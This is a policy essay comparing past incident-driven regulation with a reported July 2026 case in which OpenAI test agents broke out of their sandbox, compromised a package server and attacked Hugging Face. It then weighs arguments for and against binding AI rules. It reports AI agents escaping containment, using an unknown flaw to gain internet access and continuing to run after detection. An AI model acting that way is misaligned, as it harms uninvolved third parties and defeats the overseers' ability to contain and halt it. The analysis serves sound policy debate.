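President Roosevelt signed the new Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, just over eight months after the first reports. According to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the public outcry both changed the bill and got it through Congress. USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* explains that the act required manufacturers to submit an application showing that a new drug was safe before selling it. This requirement closed the gap that had allowed the deaths, which a bill drafted before they occurred might not have done.

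Ballentine credits the law with preventing a disaster in the United States 25 years later like the one in Germany and England, where the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects. She worked for the FDA, so this is an agency's view of its own powers. She adds that another pending drug bill passed in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If so, a disaster that happened mostly abroad was enough to move Congress, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to pass laws before a major disaster at home.

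As in July 2026, people outside the company raised the alarm, and the company had released something dangerous without an adequate check. But the elixir killed over 100 people and was on sale, whereas most of the July agents ran on a research model. There was also no dispute in 1937 about what had gone wrong or what test would have caught it. A few simple animal experiments would have shown that the elixir was lethal, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model will break out.

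### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partially melted down. It was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

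Regulators acted quickly. *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*, compiled by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, records that on July 2 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the station's other reactor to stay shut until it was assured that the plant could run safely. In October it issued the operator a notice of violation. It later changed its requirements for emergency planning, operator training, control-room design and radiation protection. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists, among the major changes in the agency's history, stationing at least two resident inspectors at every plant site and requiring plants to notify the agency immediately of serious events.

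The industry also began to police itself. In October 1979 an official inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, recommended that nuclear companies develop their own standards of excellence. Within nine months of the accident, they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote safety and reliability, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by NEI, the industry's trade association. INPO, sometimes cited as a model for self-regulation, developed alongside a regulator that had just kept a reactor closed, so its history is poor evidence of what an industry body achieves on its own.

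The NRC's *Three Mile Island Accident* claims that all of these changes significantly enhanced reactor safety. That is plausible but hard to prove, because serious accidents are so rare. About 100 American reactors running for 30 years give about 3,000 reactor-years. If the risk had stayed at one serious accident per 3,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. The lack of serious accidents since 1979 is therefore consistent with the rules having worked, but it would also be fairly likely if they had done little.

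Of the four cases, this is the closest to July in the harm done. It seriously damaged a facility and frightened people, but killed nobody. It is also the best evidence that a rule can follow an event without deaths. The main difference is that the NRC already existed, employed people who understood reactors, and could order a shutdown without waiting for Congress. A meltdown at a licensed plant is also hard to hide from the NRC, whereas OpenAI itself did not know for days what its agents had done.

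Such a regulator can also count events that fall short of an accident. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* explains that a near miss in nuclear regulation is an event that raises the risk of core damage enough for the NRC to send an inspection team. AI developers have no such outside threshold, so each company decides for itself which escapes are serious.

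### TWA Flight 514 and confidential reporting

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. All 92 people aboard died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Investigators concluded that the crew descended too early because the approach chart showed the altitude restrictions poorly and the crew misunderstood an air traffic control phrase.

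The investigators also found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Jackman (2016) recounts in *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years* that the United crew realised what had happened only after landing and told their company, which issued a cautionary notice, but the TWA crew still made the same error.

These two flights are close to a controlled comparison, because the error and the location were the same and chance decided which aircraft hit the ground. The near miss led to a company notice, while the crash led to calls for ground-warning equipment, changes in air traffic control language and a national system through which crews could report mistakes in confidence. That system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, was set up within about two years, and NASA has run it since 1976.

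The system collects voluntary reports and sends out alerts about the hazards they describe. One issue of NASA's newsletter on the reports lists alerts about a faulty autopilot part in a Boeing 747 and ambiguous taxiway signs at a Louisiana airport. These examples show that the system finds hazards that someone could fix. It is much harder to establish how many crashes it has prevented, because nobody can count the accidents that would have happened if the hazards had not been fixed.

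As with the United flight, the warnings before the July breakout stayed largely inside one company. In aviation, however, a crash killed 92 people before anyone set up a way to share such warnings. The industry also already had federal oversight and independent accident investigators, who found the earlier near miss. The programme that followed was voluntary, so the case supports learning from incidents more directly than it supports binding rules.

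### The 2014 laboratory accidents and the pause on virus research

In June 2014 an accident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed as many as 75 scientists to anthrax. A few weeks later FDA employees found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox. Both figures come from *US moratorium on gain of function* (2020), a blog's copy of a report from the magazine *The Scientist*. The CDC also admitted to sending a deadly strain of bird flu to a laboratory that had asked for a milder one, according to Modern Ghana's *White House to Cut Funding for Risky Biological Study*. Neither report mentions a death.

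On October 17, about four months after the anthrax accident, the government paused new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" studies, which make a pathogen more capable of causing disease or spreading. The pause covered work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reported that the government also asked scientists already doing such work, whoever paid for it, to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service.

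The rule addressed a different problem from the accidents that prompted it. The accidents involved careless handling of anthrax, smallpox and bird flu, most of which better storage and labelling would have addressed. Officials reasoned that if leading government laboratories could make such mistakes, they should reconsider the risks of creating more dangerous viruses at all. HHS, the federal health department, wrote in a question-and-answer sheet that the accidents had caused the government to "re-assess the risk/benefit calculus". The debate over this research was also already years old. Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that experiments making bird flu spread between ferrets had already led to a year-long halt.

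An argument from the July breakout to rules on frontier models in general has the same form. The breakout revealed lax practice at a leading laboratory, and the worry is that the same laxity would be more harmful with a more dangerous system. That inference is reasonable, but critics can attack it because a flaw in a package server is weak evidence of how dangerous the next model will be.

The pause had its intended immediate effect. The flu researcher Yoshihiro Kawaoka, for example, said he would start no new experiments of this kind. No one can know whether the pause prevented an accident. The government could act within months because it was funding the research and ran several of the laboratories at fault. Private companies fund most frontier AI work, so officials cannot stop it by withholding grants.

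### How much the four cases can prove

| Event | Deaths | How it came to light | Authority in place | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Over 100 | Doctors reported deaths | FDA, with weak powers | Law requiring evidence of safety before sale | About 8 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Meltdown at a licensed plant | NRC, able to order a shutdown | New federal requirements; INPO | 3 months for the shutdown order; 9 for INPO |
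| TWA Flight 514, 1974 | 92 | Crash; investigators found the earlier near miss | Federal aviation authorities | Voluntary, confidential reporting system | Up to 2 years |
| Laboratory accidents, 2014 | None reported | Federal agencies admitted them | Government as owner and funder | Pause on new funding | About 4 months |
| OpenAI breakout, July 2026 | None | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No federal agency that licenses frontier models | In dispute | |

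In both cases without deaths, officials acted under powers they already had. The only new statute followed more than 100 deaths, and a bill was already pending. This suggests that an AI breakout with no casualties is more likely to lead to agency action than to a new law, but AI has no agency like the NRC to take that action. Four cases are also far too few to establish a pattern.

The cases in this section were also chosen because regulation followed them, so they cannot show that incident-driven law usually works, or even that incidents usually lead to law. A fair test would need a list of serious incidents compiled without regard to what happened next. The history of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act alone includes several that would count against the claim that incidents usually lead to law. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner at the time, complained of deaths and blindness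 from the drug dinitrophenol, liver damage from the drug cinchophen, and poisonings from radium preparations, but none of these had been enough to advance the bill.

The favourable assessments of the drug law and the nuclear reforms are also harder to rely on because they come mainly from the agencies that gained powers from them. However, the cases weaken the objection that laws made after an incident are bound to be hasty and badly aimed, since Congress had been working on the drug bill for years. That objection may still hold for AI, where the proposals are newer.

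### Why a near miss can make people less careful

Research on near misses gives a more direct reason to doubt that a harmless breakout will lead to caution. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. Their paper *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) reports an experiment in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the one who failed.

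In the next set of studies, participants saw data on failures and then chose between a safer and a riskier course. One group also read a paragraph about an earlier near miss, and that group was more inclined to take the risk.

Some of this could be rational. Suppose a homeowner thinks a certain kind of storm is equally likely to flood 10% or 50% of the houses in its path, for an expected risk of 30%. If one such storm leaves the house dry, the lower figure becomes more probable (64%), and the expected risk falls to about 24%. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this explanation did not fit their results well. Their participants felt safer without necessarily believing that the probability of failure had fallen.

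Studies in other settings found the same effect. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes two that Dillon and Tinsley ran with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University. In one, people who had escaped flood damage by luck chose less flood insurance than people without that experience, and some chose none. In the other, people who had had a lucky escape were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The effect appeared among specialists in risk and natural disasters as well as members of the public.

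How people interpret a near miss affects how they respond to it. In a later hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that a near miss with no bad consequences made people more optimistic and less likely to protect themselves, while one that came with vivid negative information did not. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, concludes from this line of research that stressing that only luck prevented a disaster removes the false reassurance, but leaves people only about as cautious as if they had heard nothing.

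Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996, which found no sign that people in South Carolina took the second less seriously after the first had missed them. But BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam debris had struck space shuttles on at least seven launches before the strike that doomed Columbia, and that the crews survived those earlier strikes by luck.

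OpenAI's decision to resume testing after agents took over its package server looks much like the behaviour in these experiments. It is less certain that legislators will react to the events of July in the same way. The experiments measured how individuals rate managers, buy insurance and decide to evacuate, without the campaigners, reporters and rival companies who argue over an event in public. Three Mile Island hurt nobody and still transformed the nuclear industry's rules, but its wrecked reactor was more visible to the public than the stolen credentials and logs left by the attack on Hugging Face.

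## Arguments for binding rules

People who wanted the July attack to lead to law had to argue that it was a reason to act even though luck had prevented worse harm. Much of their case appears in three documents. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called for hearings and new statutes on behalf of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. On September 3, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, described the agents' behaviour as a warning shot. The five signers, who include Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech of Illinois, sponsored the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation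 (ARI, 2026), 20 organisations and five individuals asked for binding federal standards.

These three sources are not independent, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, signed both the statement and the letter, and Public Citizen is one of the 20 organisations.

### Outsiders carried a risk they had not accepted

Branch objects mainly to who made the decisions. OpenAI chose to build a model with these abilities, chose the test and its conditions, and chose to run it without some safeguards. Hugging Face and the Modal customer whose application the agents took over had no part in those choices but bore some of the consequences. Branch argues that if a company's decisions can seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, enforceable public standards should govern those decisions. Branch concludes that Congress should not leave them to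 the companies with the strongest commercial reason to move quickly.

He overstates one premise when he writes that OpenAI intentionally left off the safeguards meant to contain the model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop a model from hacking, but the sandbox and network controls were on, and they failed. His argument still holds, because a company that removes one protection on purpose has more reason to make sure the others work.

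A harder problem is that consent is a very demanding test. Every driver puts strangers at risk without their consent, and so does every company that sells software with an undiscovered flaw. Courts usually ask whether a risk was reasonable, not whether everyone exposed to it had agreed. Testing a model's hacking ability also benefits the public, because without it nobody would know before release what the model could do.

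Other people on the road cannot refuse the risk that drivers pose, so drivers need licences and must obey speed limits they did not write. Lack of consent is a good argument for having some public standard, but how strict it should be depends on the size of the risk, which the argument leaves open. The usual alternative to rules made in advance is compensation, but victims cannot seek it until they know who harmed them. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and did not learn whose they were until a week later.

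### OpenAI saw warnings and kept testing

ARI's co-signers argue that government, not AI companies, should set the standards for testing. Their reason is that companies have so far set most of their own testing rules, and this arrangement failed at OpenAI despite having several chances to work in the weeks before the attack.

The July case fits their premises well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's own report that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. OpenAI let a run continue after the June 27 alarm and restarted cyber tests two days after it found the package server compromised. Nobody outside the company could order a halt.

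OpenAI also set the limits of the outside review. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began after the last of the missed warnings, so the review covered the attack but not the decisions that had allowed testing to continue.

One company's lapse is still weak evidence against self-regulation in general, and regulated industries miss warnings too. Airlines already had federal oversight when TWA Flight 514 repeated another crew's mistake. Officials may also struggle to notice problems inside an AI laboratory. Fiona Phillips, who leads the AI practice at the law firm Marks & Clerk, says in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* that governments lack the companies' technical expertise and knowledge of what is happening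 inside the models. She is worried about unequal power, but this gap is equally a reason to doubt that a regulator would have spotted the danger in June. The companies have meanwhile made changes of their own. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test.

A rule could require a developer to stop a test once agents take control of a system outside their sandbox, and to record who approved the restart and why. Such a rule need not depend on officials spotting anything. OpenAI's responders had found such a takeover by July 5. The companies' improvements came after Hugging Face had made the attack public, so they are better evidence of what companies do under scrutiny than of what they do when left alone. Daryl Flack of the security firm Avella Security told the International Bar Association that if people treat anything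 that slows development as a barrier to innovation, accountability can quickly become something to deal with afterwards.

### Competition penalises a company that slows down alone

Some of the evidence for this argument comes from "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in late July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause now. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their reason, which is that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

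Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, two developers must each decide whether to pause after a breakout. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first developer. The second developer faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
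| Developer carries on | 4 | 2 |

The developer gets 1 more by carrying on than by pausing if its rival pauses, and 2 more if its rival carries on. Both therefore carry on and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. A penalty of more than 2 for carrying on makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the authority catches only half the violations, the penalty has to be more than 4. The argument therefore holds only for a rule that someone can check as well as enforce.

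Events in 2026 do not fully fit the table, because companies did pause alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training. But the pauses seem to have been short. Axios reported on August 26 that OpenAI was still delaying its Astra model, and OpenAI had unveiled it by September 3. A company can evidently pause for some weeks after a public embarrassment, but it may not be able to pause for a year.

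Companies could also agree on a common rule without a law. Bores and colleagues want the frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties can verify, since development is likely to move faster than government. They do not see it as a replacement for state, federal or international action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also blames commercial incentives for spurring a race to the bottom, and wants companies to coordinate while legislation is under way. He concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

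A private agreement to pause is weak because it changes none of the four numbers in the table, so each company still gains by breaking it unless the others can detect and punish the breach. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race but questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is currently winning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI made this request in September. Given the numbers in the table, one would expect such a request from a company that wants to be careful without losing ground.

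The strongest objection to the competition argument is that American law does not bind Chinese developers. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a slowdown at home would give the lead to China, where openly available models are closing the gap. This is a serious objection to any rule that would delay development by months, but a weak one to a duty to report a breakout or seal a sandbox properly, which should take days. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" included countries in their premise, so their reasoning leads to an international agreement, with American law as only one part.

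### The next breakout may do more harm

In July, agents attacked systems outside their assignment. Developers are building more capable models, which could do more damage if they behaved the same way. On this view, rules should be in place before that happens. Branch makes this argument in general terms. Amodei made a more specific version of it in September, warning that within six to 12 months sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

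That is far worse than the harm on record. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. How much harm a breakout does also depends not only on the models' abilities but on how quickly someone notices it. OpenAI took eleven days to detect suspicious activity in July but detected September's escape within minutes. If detection improves faster than the agents do, the next breakout could do less harm than the last.

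Quick detection, however, helps only if a person or an automated system then stops the run. In September, OpenAI's agent kept running for two hours after the company detected its escape. The July agents spread across Hugging Face's clusters in less than a day, and faster agents would need less time.

Timing is a further difficulty for both sides. Amodei's window runs from about March to September 2027. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, but Illinois's independent audits begin only in 2028. As Tam points out in *United States*, the mandatory proposals in Congress have yet to become law. If Amodei is right, the audits will come too late for the first dangerous models. If he is wrong, legislators have time to write better rules. Either way, the argument favours a power that an authority can use at short notice over detailed requirements written around the models of 2026.

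### An unneeded rule and an irreversible loss

Supporters of binding rules argue that when the danger is uncertain, legislators should risk passing an unnecessary rule rather than risk failing to pass one that would have prevented a disaster. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, but nobody can bring back the dead or recall a self-spreading agent from millions of machines. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reason this way about light duties such as registering large models with the government. If the law covers a company by accident, that company does some unnecessary paperwork, a burden they consider practically negligible compared with the possible harms.

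Let C be the total cost of the rule, L the loss it is meant to prevent, and d the amount by which it lowers the probability of that loss over the same period. The rule is worth having if d × L is greater than C, or equivalently, if d is greater than C ÷ L.

If C is $20 million and L is $1 billion, C ÷ L is 0.02, so the rule has to lower the probability of the loss by more than two percentage points. Both figures are illustrative, although Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft bill would also allow the government to seek a halt at $1 billion in damage.

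That reduction, d, is the probability p of the loss without the rule multiplied by the share e of the risk that the rule removes, or d = p × e. Suppose the loss has a 3% chance of happening without the rule. A rule that removes half of the risk lowers that chance by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $15 million, less than the rule's $20 million cost. A rule that removes 80% of the risk lowers it by 2.4 points, which is worth $24 million, more than the cost. The next table shows how likely the loss has to be for a $20 million rule to break even.

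| Share of the risk the rule removes | Break-even probability if the loss is $1 billion | Break-even probability if the loss is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 25% | 8% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.2% |

Nobody knows the probability p. The July attack is strong evidence that breakouts happen, but a loss of $1 billion requires several further steps that no one has observed. If the probability is 0.1%, even a rule that works perfectly is worth only $1 million in the $1 billion case, so a person who holds that estimate should reject it. Someone who estimates 10% should accept the rule if it removes more than a fifth of the risk.

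A rule can be worth its cost even when p is unknown. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally likely should use the average, about 5%, and the rule is then worth its cost if it removes more than about 40% of the risk. The high estimate contributes nearly all of that average, which is why people who disagree about the danger seldom persuade each other with such calculations, and why the choice of L matters so much. If L is Amodei's forecast instead of $1 billion, almost any rule that reduces the risk at all is worth its cost, though a rule that doesn't reduce it isn't worth its cost at any value of L.

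The argument also depends on repeal being easier than it is. Casper and colleagues admit that rules and liabilities tend to grow and can harm industry, but reply that new rules would follow only if information gathered under the old ones persuaded policymakers. That addresses the fear that a modest rule will expand, but a useless rule could still stay in force. If the $20 million is a yearly cost and repeal takes ten years, the mistake costs $200 million, which is a fifth of the illustrative loss rather than a fiftieth. An expiry date in the statute would limit this cost.

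Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei, who wants development to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a rule holds back medical research, the people who die in the meantime are an irreversible loss that belongs in C. That loss could be larger than all the others for a limit on training or release, but it is close to zero for a duty to report incidents.

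### How much evidence should come first?

Many people who accept that AI needs rules still want better evidence before legislators act. Casper and colleagues collect several examples. California members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models, writing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in a 2024 article that any highly committal policy should rest on strong evidence of the risks it addresses.

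Casper and colleagues object that the evidence is biased because companies do much of the research on their own products and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Other industries have used the same demand for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

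Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including incident reports, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and written procedures for shutting a system down. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully achieved one, a government institute that studies AI.

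They also explain why companies may not produce this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers commonly advise businesses against writing down dangers, since an opponent could use the document in court. A company that looks for problems and records them is then worse off than one that does not look. A legal duty to keep records removes the advantage of not looking.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. By 2025, Bommasani's group accepted that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and recommended that government require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public. It also suggested that policymakers agree in advance how to respond to particular findings, so that people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do about it. Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 article for not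 disclosing that five of its authors had industry ties, but the 2025 article lists such ties.

The standard for substantive rules remains in dispute, and the July attack supports the case for them less than campaigners suggest. It confirmed the prediction that agents might leave their sandbox and attack a third party. But it gave no evidence of mass casualties, the harm that the California members of Congress considered unproven. ARI's co-signers write that catastrophic risk "should now be clear", which is a stronger claim than the incidents support.

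Casper and colleagues also rely on a clearer distinction between process and substance than exists. An outside risk assessment is a process rule if the developer only has to publish it, but if the developer needs the assessor's approval to release the model, it becomes a limit on release and the higher standard of evidence should apply.

### Reporting duties, testing rules and release limits

The case for gathering evidence supports only reporting and disclosure duties, and the argument from unequal errors currently supports little more. Reporting imposes so little burden that it passes the break-even test even when a loss is unlikely, provided someone uses the reports to reduce the risk. A release limit passes only if the loss is very large or fairly likely.

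The complaint about unaccepted risk and the record of ignored warnings support rules that go beyond reporting. Both concern what happened during a test, so they justify standards for sandboxes and a duty to stop a run that has gone wrong. They give little support for limits on release, because the research model that led the attack was never meant for the public. The arguments from competition and rising capability could justify limits on release or on the pace of training, but they depend more than the others on forecasts and on what China does.

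Some proposals fit the July attack poorly for this reason. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that voluntary testing cannot replace a government review before deployment. He may be right, but the July agents escaped before any deployment. The proposal from the coalition that wrote to the Senate fits better because it would require independent evaluations before companies use a model internally as well as before they release it. The coalition also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

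Yet such evaluations often have to run with a model's filters off, as ExploitGym did. A law that required more of these evaluations without setting a standard for the sandbox would create more opportunities for a breakout.

Branch's proposals include incident reporting, independent assessments, evaluations before deployment, cybersecurity standards for frontier systems and a government power to intervene. Support for some of these extends beyond consumer groups. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Of Branch's proposals, only the security standards and the power to intervene could have affected the July run while it was under way. But the power to intervene would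 have been useless unless OpenAI had been required to tell someone about the June 27 alarm.

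## Arguments against binding rules

Few opponents of AI regulation reject every possible rule. President Trump comes closest. On September 14 he argued that the government already has enough authority over AI companies and called warnings of catastrophe a "HOAX" (MeriTalk, *Rep. Casar*). On September 29 he promised never to "stifle" the technology and told reporters that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI" (Associated Press, *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Yet the voluntary accord that he and six technology executives signed that day allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

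Other sceptics are more open to regulation. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas warns that heavy regulation would hand the lead to China, but he hopes the next Congress will find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to an Associated Press report carried by the television station WFTV. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light-touch regulation in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* and points out that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto.

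Two common objections would rule out any new binding rule if they were correct. One is that breakouts are an engineering problem, and the other is that existing law already gives companies enough reason to be careful. The remaining objections depend on what a rule punishes, when legislators write it and whom it burdens, so they are much stronger against some rules than others.

### Better engineering instead of law

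Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on September 15, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026). He argued that safety is an engineering problem, and advised companies to move as fast as they can but to pause if they sense that they are losing control (ETV Bharat, 2026). He also thinks market forces already keep companies from releasing products they don't trust (Infobae, 2026).

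The July attack supports this view. A sandbox with no route to the internet, tasks that agents could solve, and a monitor able to end a run would probably have prevented it. Engineers, unlike legislators, know how to build these things. Better evaluators would also help, since one contractor's mistake led to incidents at three companies. In *AI Experts Say That the ‘Rogue AI’ Scare Was Overblown* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site Townhall, the software founder Abhi Kumar blames an impossible task in an insecure sandbox. Townhall itself goes further, claiming that OpenAI's engineers watched the escape and decided to see how far it would go. But nobody at OpenAI recognised the July attack while it was happening, though staff did let a run continue after the June alarm.

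Huang's argument about markets is weaker because it concerns products. Customers can refuse to buy an unreliable model, but the research model behind most of the attack was never for sale, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in that test. His advice to pause when a company loses control of a model assumes that the company notices. Kumar criticizes OpenAI on similar grounds, saying that nobody was watching the agents during the run. That was a management failure, which a better sandbox would not have fixed.

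Law and engineering are also less separate than Huang suggests, since a law can require a result and leave the method to engineers. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* proposes tying safeguards to an agent's powers. An agent that only summarises memos would face light requirements. One that can log into production systems or run code would need an isolated environment, limited credentials, logs, human approval for major actions and a reliable way to shut it down. According to the article, regulators can easily observe such powers, because a system either can or cannot reach a protected database. They were harder to observe in July, when OpenAI's agents used a flaw unknown to the company to get internet access it had not given them. A rule based on permissions would therefore also have to cover powers that agents acquire during a run.

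The engineering objection is a good reason not to specify sandbox design in a statute, but it doesn't justify letting a company that has found its sandbox broken resume testing without being accountable to anyone.

### Can lawsuits do the work of regulation?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also prefers liability to new rules. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, holds a similar view. He wants meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks but told a *Politico* event that the legal system for such attacks already works well. "I'm not even sure that we need to reinvent the wheel," he said, as quoted in Townhall's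 *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026). He thinks the main task is to enforce existing law and adapt it to AI.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when a company knows more about its own risks than any official does, because the company, rather than legislators, chooses the precautions and pays if it chooses badly. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said at a congressional panel in October that lawyers would pursue the company, not the model. He described the usual route, a negligence claim, which requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

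The incentive works only if the company expects to pay roughly as much as the harm it causes. Suppose a breakout would do $30 million of damage and a $12 million precaution would prevent it. A company certain to pay would take the precaution. But if the victim has a one-in-three chance of discovering the harm, identifying the company and winning in court, the company expects to pay only $10 million and saves money by taking the risk. Tripling the damages would restore the incentive, but ordinary compensation covers only the harm itself.

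Some victims of breakouts do not discover them on their own. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* notes that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached learned of the breach only when Anthropic told them months later. Hugging Face noticed its attackers, but it is a technology company with its own security staff.

Very large losses pose another problem. A company with $20 billion in assets cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so the most it can lose in a lawsuit is a fifth of the harm. The October panel discussed mandatory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents. Insurance could close much of this gap, but requiring companies to buy it would itself be a binding rule.

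Computer-crime law has a different weakness, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult when no person meant the agent to break in. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that existing law may hold nobody responsible if an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. His warning fits criminal law best, because negligence does not require intent. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* points out that California has already barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

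Mondaq suggests a way around the difficulty of proving carelessness. American courts can hold someone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity", such as blasting, responsible for harm even if they were careful. One of the six factors courts consider is whether reasonable care could have removed the risk. Blaming the July attack on a badly built sandbox implies that it could have, which weakens the case for applying this doctrine. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would avoid the dispute by making developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, but liability that depends on such a bill is not an alternative to legislation.

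The administration has itself asked for more than lawsuits. On October 9 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up that month, told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "Delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stanciuc. The demand for reporting makes sense because a victim who has not heard of a breakout cannot sue over it. Liability is a reasonable substitute for detailed rules when the victim knows what happened and the company can pay, but it cannot replace a duty to report because it depends on reporting.

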